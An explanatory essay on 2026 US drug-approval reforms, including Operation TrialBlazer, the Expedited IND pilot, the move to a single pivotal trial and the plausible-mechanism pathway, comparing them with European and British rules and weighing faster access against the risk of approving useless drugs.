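In June 2026 HHS launched Operation TrialBlazer, partly because it feared losing early research to China and Australia. Pagliarulo and DiAngelo point out in *Making sense of Operation TrialBlazer* that many of the operation's FDA policies were already under way.

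The plan breaks down the time before a first human trial. An average of 380 days pass between a company's request for advice from the FDA and its Investigational New Drug (IND) application. The company can go ahead 30 days after applying unless the FDA objects, but ethics review and hospital contracts can then add up to 13 months. The FDA's formal review is therefore about 4% of a wait that can exceed two years, and it takes about as long as the equivalent step in China and Australia.

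Companies cause part of the delay by preparing data that nobody requires yet. For example, some show that a drug stays stable in storage for more than six months, when the FDA asks only for enough stability data to cover the planned trial. In June the FDA (2026) published clearer instructions on manufacturing data. By the agency's own estimate, these can save companies 6 to 12 months, but a company that already submitted only what it needed will save no time.

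The Expedited IND pilot is meant to shorten the preparation further. Universities and other research institutions will help companies write their applications, and the FDA will review each part as it arrives. When it announced the final design in September, the FDA (2026) said that first-in-human trials "may take up to two years to complete" in the United States. FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) gives nine months for China. Applications closed on 30 October, so it is too early for results. RAPS's *Acting FDA commissioner touts strong interest in early-stage trial pilot* reports that the acting commissioner has described strong public interest.

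The table shows which delays the main reforms could reduce.

| Reform | Latest step | Delay it addresses | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer rules on early manufacturing data | Published in June 2026 | Institutional | Making and testing the first batches |
| Expedited IND pilot | Applications closed in October 2026 | Institutional | Animal studies, dosing volunteers |
| One pivotal trial | Draft guidance, June 2026 | Statistical and institutional | Follow-up in the remaining trial |
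| Plausible-mechanism pathway | Draft guidance, February 2026 | Statistical, mainly for rare diseases | Finding late harms |

HHS also wants a single ethics committee to review each trial for all participating hospitals, instead of a separate committee at each one. The FDA is considering a rule to require this. A single review is probably among the safest ways to save time, because having dozens of committees read the same document adds little protection.

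### One pivotal trial or two

The most disputed reform concerns pivotal trials, the large trials that companies run to win approval. The FDA traditionally wanted two. In February, Prasad and Makary (2026) announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that the agency would normally accept one, together with confirmatory evidence such as laboratory data or results from similar drugs. Makary was then the FDA's commissioner, and Prasad ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products. They accept that when a drug does nothing, a second trial cuts the risk of a false positive from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. But they argue that companies no longer test inert substances at random, and that knowledge of biology can now provide much of the assurance that a second trial would have given.

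Whether one trial is enough again depends on the prior. Suppose each trial has a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works. If half of all drugs tested work, about 2.7% of those approved after one trial will be useless, compared with less than 0.1% after two. If only one in ten works, those shares rise to 20% and 0.7%. Requiring two trials also means rejecting 19% of the drugs that work, instead of 10%.

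In *Redefining Regulatory Proof*, Lega, Provencher and colleagues object that the FDA's reasoning treats prior plausibility informally and does not fully account for a trial's power. The objection is strong because those two numbers determine how many mistakes the policy will cause. Lega and colleagues also value a second trial as a check on whether results hold up in other settings. The case for aducanumab, for example, would have looked much better than it was if Biogen had run only the favourable one of its two Phase III trials.

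The change is smaller than the headlines implied. The FDA approved 37% of new drug uses on a single pivotal trial between 2005 and 2012, and 42% of new drugs in 2018, according to RAPS's *Almost half of all new drug approvals in 2018*. Taylor (2020), in *Study tracks sharp drop in FDA approvals based on 2 pivotal trials*, reports that the share of approvals based on two or more pivotal trials fell by almost 30 percentage points in 20 years.

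Requiring one pivotal trial instead of two may also save less time than money. Prasad and Makary estimate that a pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million, but companies often run both trials at the same time, so dropping one saves time mainly where the two compete for the same patients.

Reactions inside and outside the agency were mixed. In *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, Al-Faruque (2026) reports that former commissioner Robert Califf thought the factors in the article reasonable but wanted more detail. Richard Pazdur, who had long led the FDA's cancer work, said the policy was one reason he had left. In STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard calls the change "self disempowerment", because the agency gives up its power to insist on good trials.

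Steinbrook (2026), in *Outrage of the Month*, is more worried about inconsistency. In March the FDA approved an old drug, leucovorin, for a rare brain condition based on published case reports and a literature review. Yet it had refused or rejected about 20 drugs for rare diseases in eight months. Steinbrook also asked whether the one-trial policy would outlast the officials who announced it. By September both officials had been replaced, but the policy had survived in a draft guidance. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) explains that a company relying on one trial will generally need either a "highly persuasive" result or "strong" confirmatory evidence. The FDA took comments until 22 September, according to Goodwin's *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026).

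### Treatments for a handful of patients

Some diseases are too rare for even one ordinary trial. The FDA announced its plausible-mechanism pathway for these diseases in November 2025, partly in response to KJ Muldoon's treatment. A company must identify the specific fault that causes the disease, show that its treatment corrects that fault, and compare the patients' progress with the known course of the untreated disease. After several patients with different mutations have done well, the FDA can consider approving the general method, so that each new version does not need an entirely new body of evidence.

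This could speed up the cure of most genetic disease, one of the more convincing parts of Amodei's forecast, but would do little for common illnesses. The law firm Troutman (2026) warns that the FDA may approve such a treatment with little safety information, and advises companies to plan early how they will collect more.

### Europe and Britain

European regulators have never had a strict two-trial rule. Their guidance since 2001 has allowed them to accept a single pivotal trial if the result is unusually convincing. Since 2006 the European Union has also granted conditional approvals, which last one year and can be renewed while the company gathers more data.

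Withdrawing a conditional approval can be slow. In 2014, the EU conditionally approved ataluren for a muscle-wasting disease in boys. Later trials failed to confirm a benefit, but the approval did not end until March 2025, after repeated reviews and appeals from families. Each year, regulators could decline to renew the approval, but this was hard to do while patients believed the drug was helping them.

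For early research, Europe is moving in the same direction as America. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a law that would cut the time to authorise a multinational trial from 106 days to 75. Britain's new rules, in force since April 2026, combine the regulator's review with the ethics review and let some low-risk trials go ahead by notification. The British government had also aimed to cut the time to set up a commercial trial from about 250 days to 150. These reforms reduce institutional delay but largely keep the same standard of proof.

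### Early access and lost knowledge

If a drug would prevent 10,000 deaths a year, a needless six-month delay results in 5,000 deaths, and those deaths matter just as much if nobody can identify the victims. Reformers who count deaths from delay therefore have a very good argument against duplicate ethics reviews and slow contracts, which save few lives. Their argument is weaker against trials, because at today's success rate, letting ten drug candidates skip them would give patients about one good drug and nine that are useless or harmful. Bad drugs can also kill many people. An FDA scientist estimated that the painkiller Vioxx caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States before its maker withdrew it in 2004.

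Opponents of early approval worry that companies will never finish the research. Their fear is reasonable, since fewer than half of the accelerated cancer approvals in Liu and colleagues' study had shown a clear benefit to patients after more than five years. The public may also distrust good drugs after learning that it has paid for useless ones. But a slow regulator can lose trust too, especially among patients who see a treatment become available abroad.

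A third group would give patients access earlier but keep assigning them to treatments at random. The pandemic was a good test of this idea. In 2020 about 100,000 Americans received plasma from people who had recovered from COVID-19, but the programme had no control group, so doctors couldn't tell whether the treatment worked. Britain's RECOVERY trial randomly assigned patients in ordinary hospitals to several treatments, with very little paperwork. Within about 100 days it showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. It later found that plasma did not reduce deaths.

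The same approach could work for a new drug that is in short supply. A government could approve it early and allocate the first doses by lottery, then compare the winners with those still waiting. Nobody would go without the drug for the sake of research, because there would not be enough for everyone. But the comparison would last only as long as the shortage. If supply met demand after two years, the lottery could show whether the drug prevents heart attacks, but probably not whether it prevents dementia.
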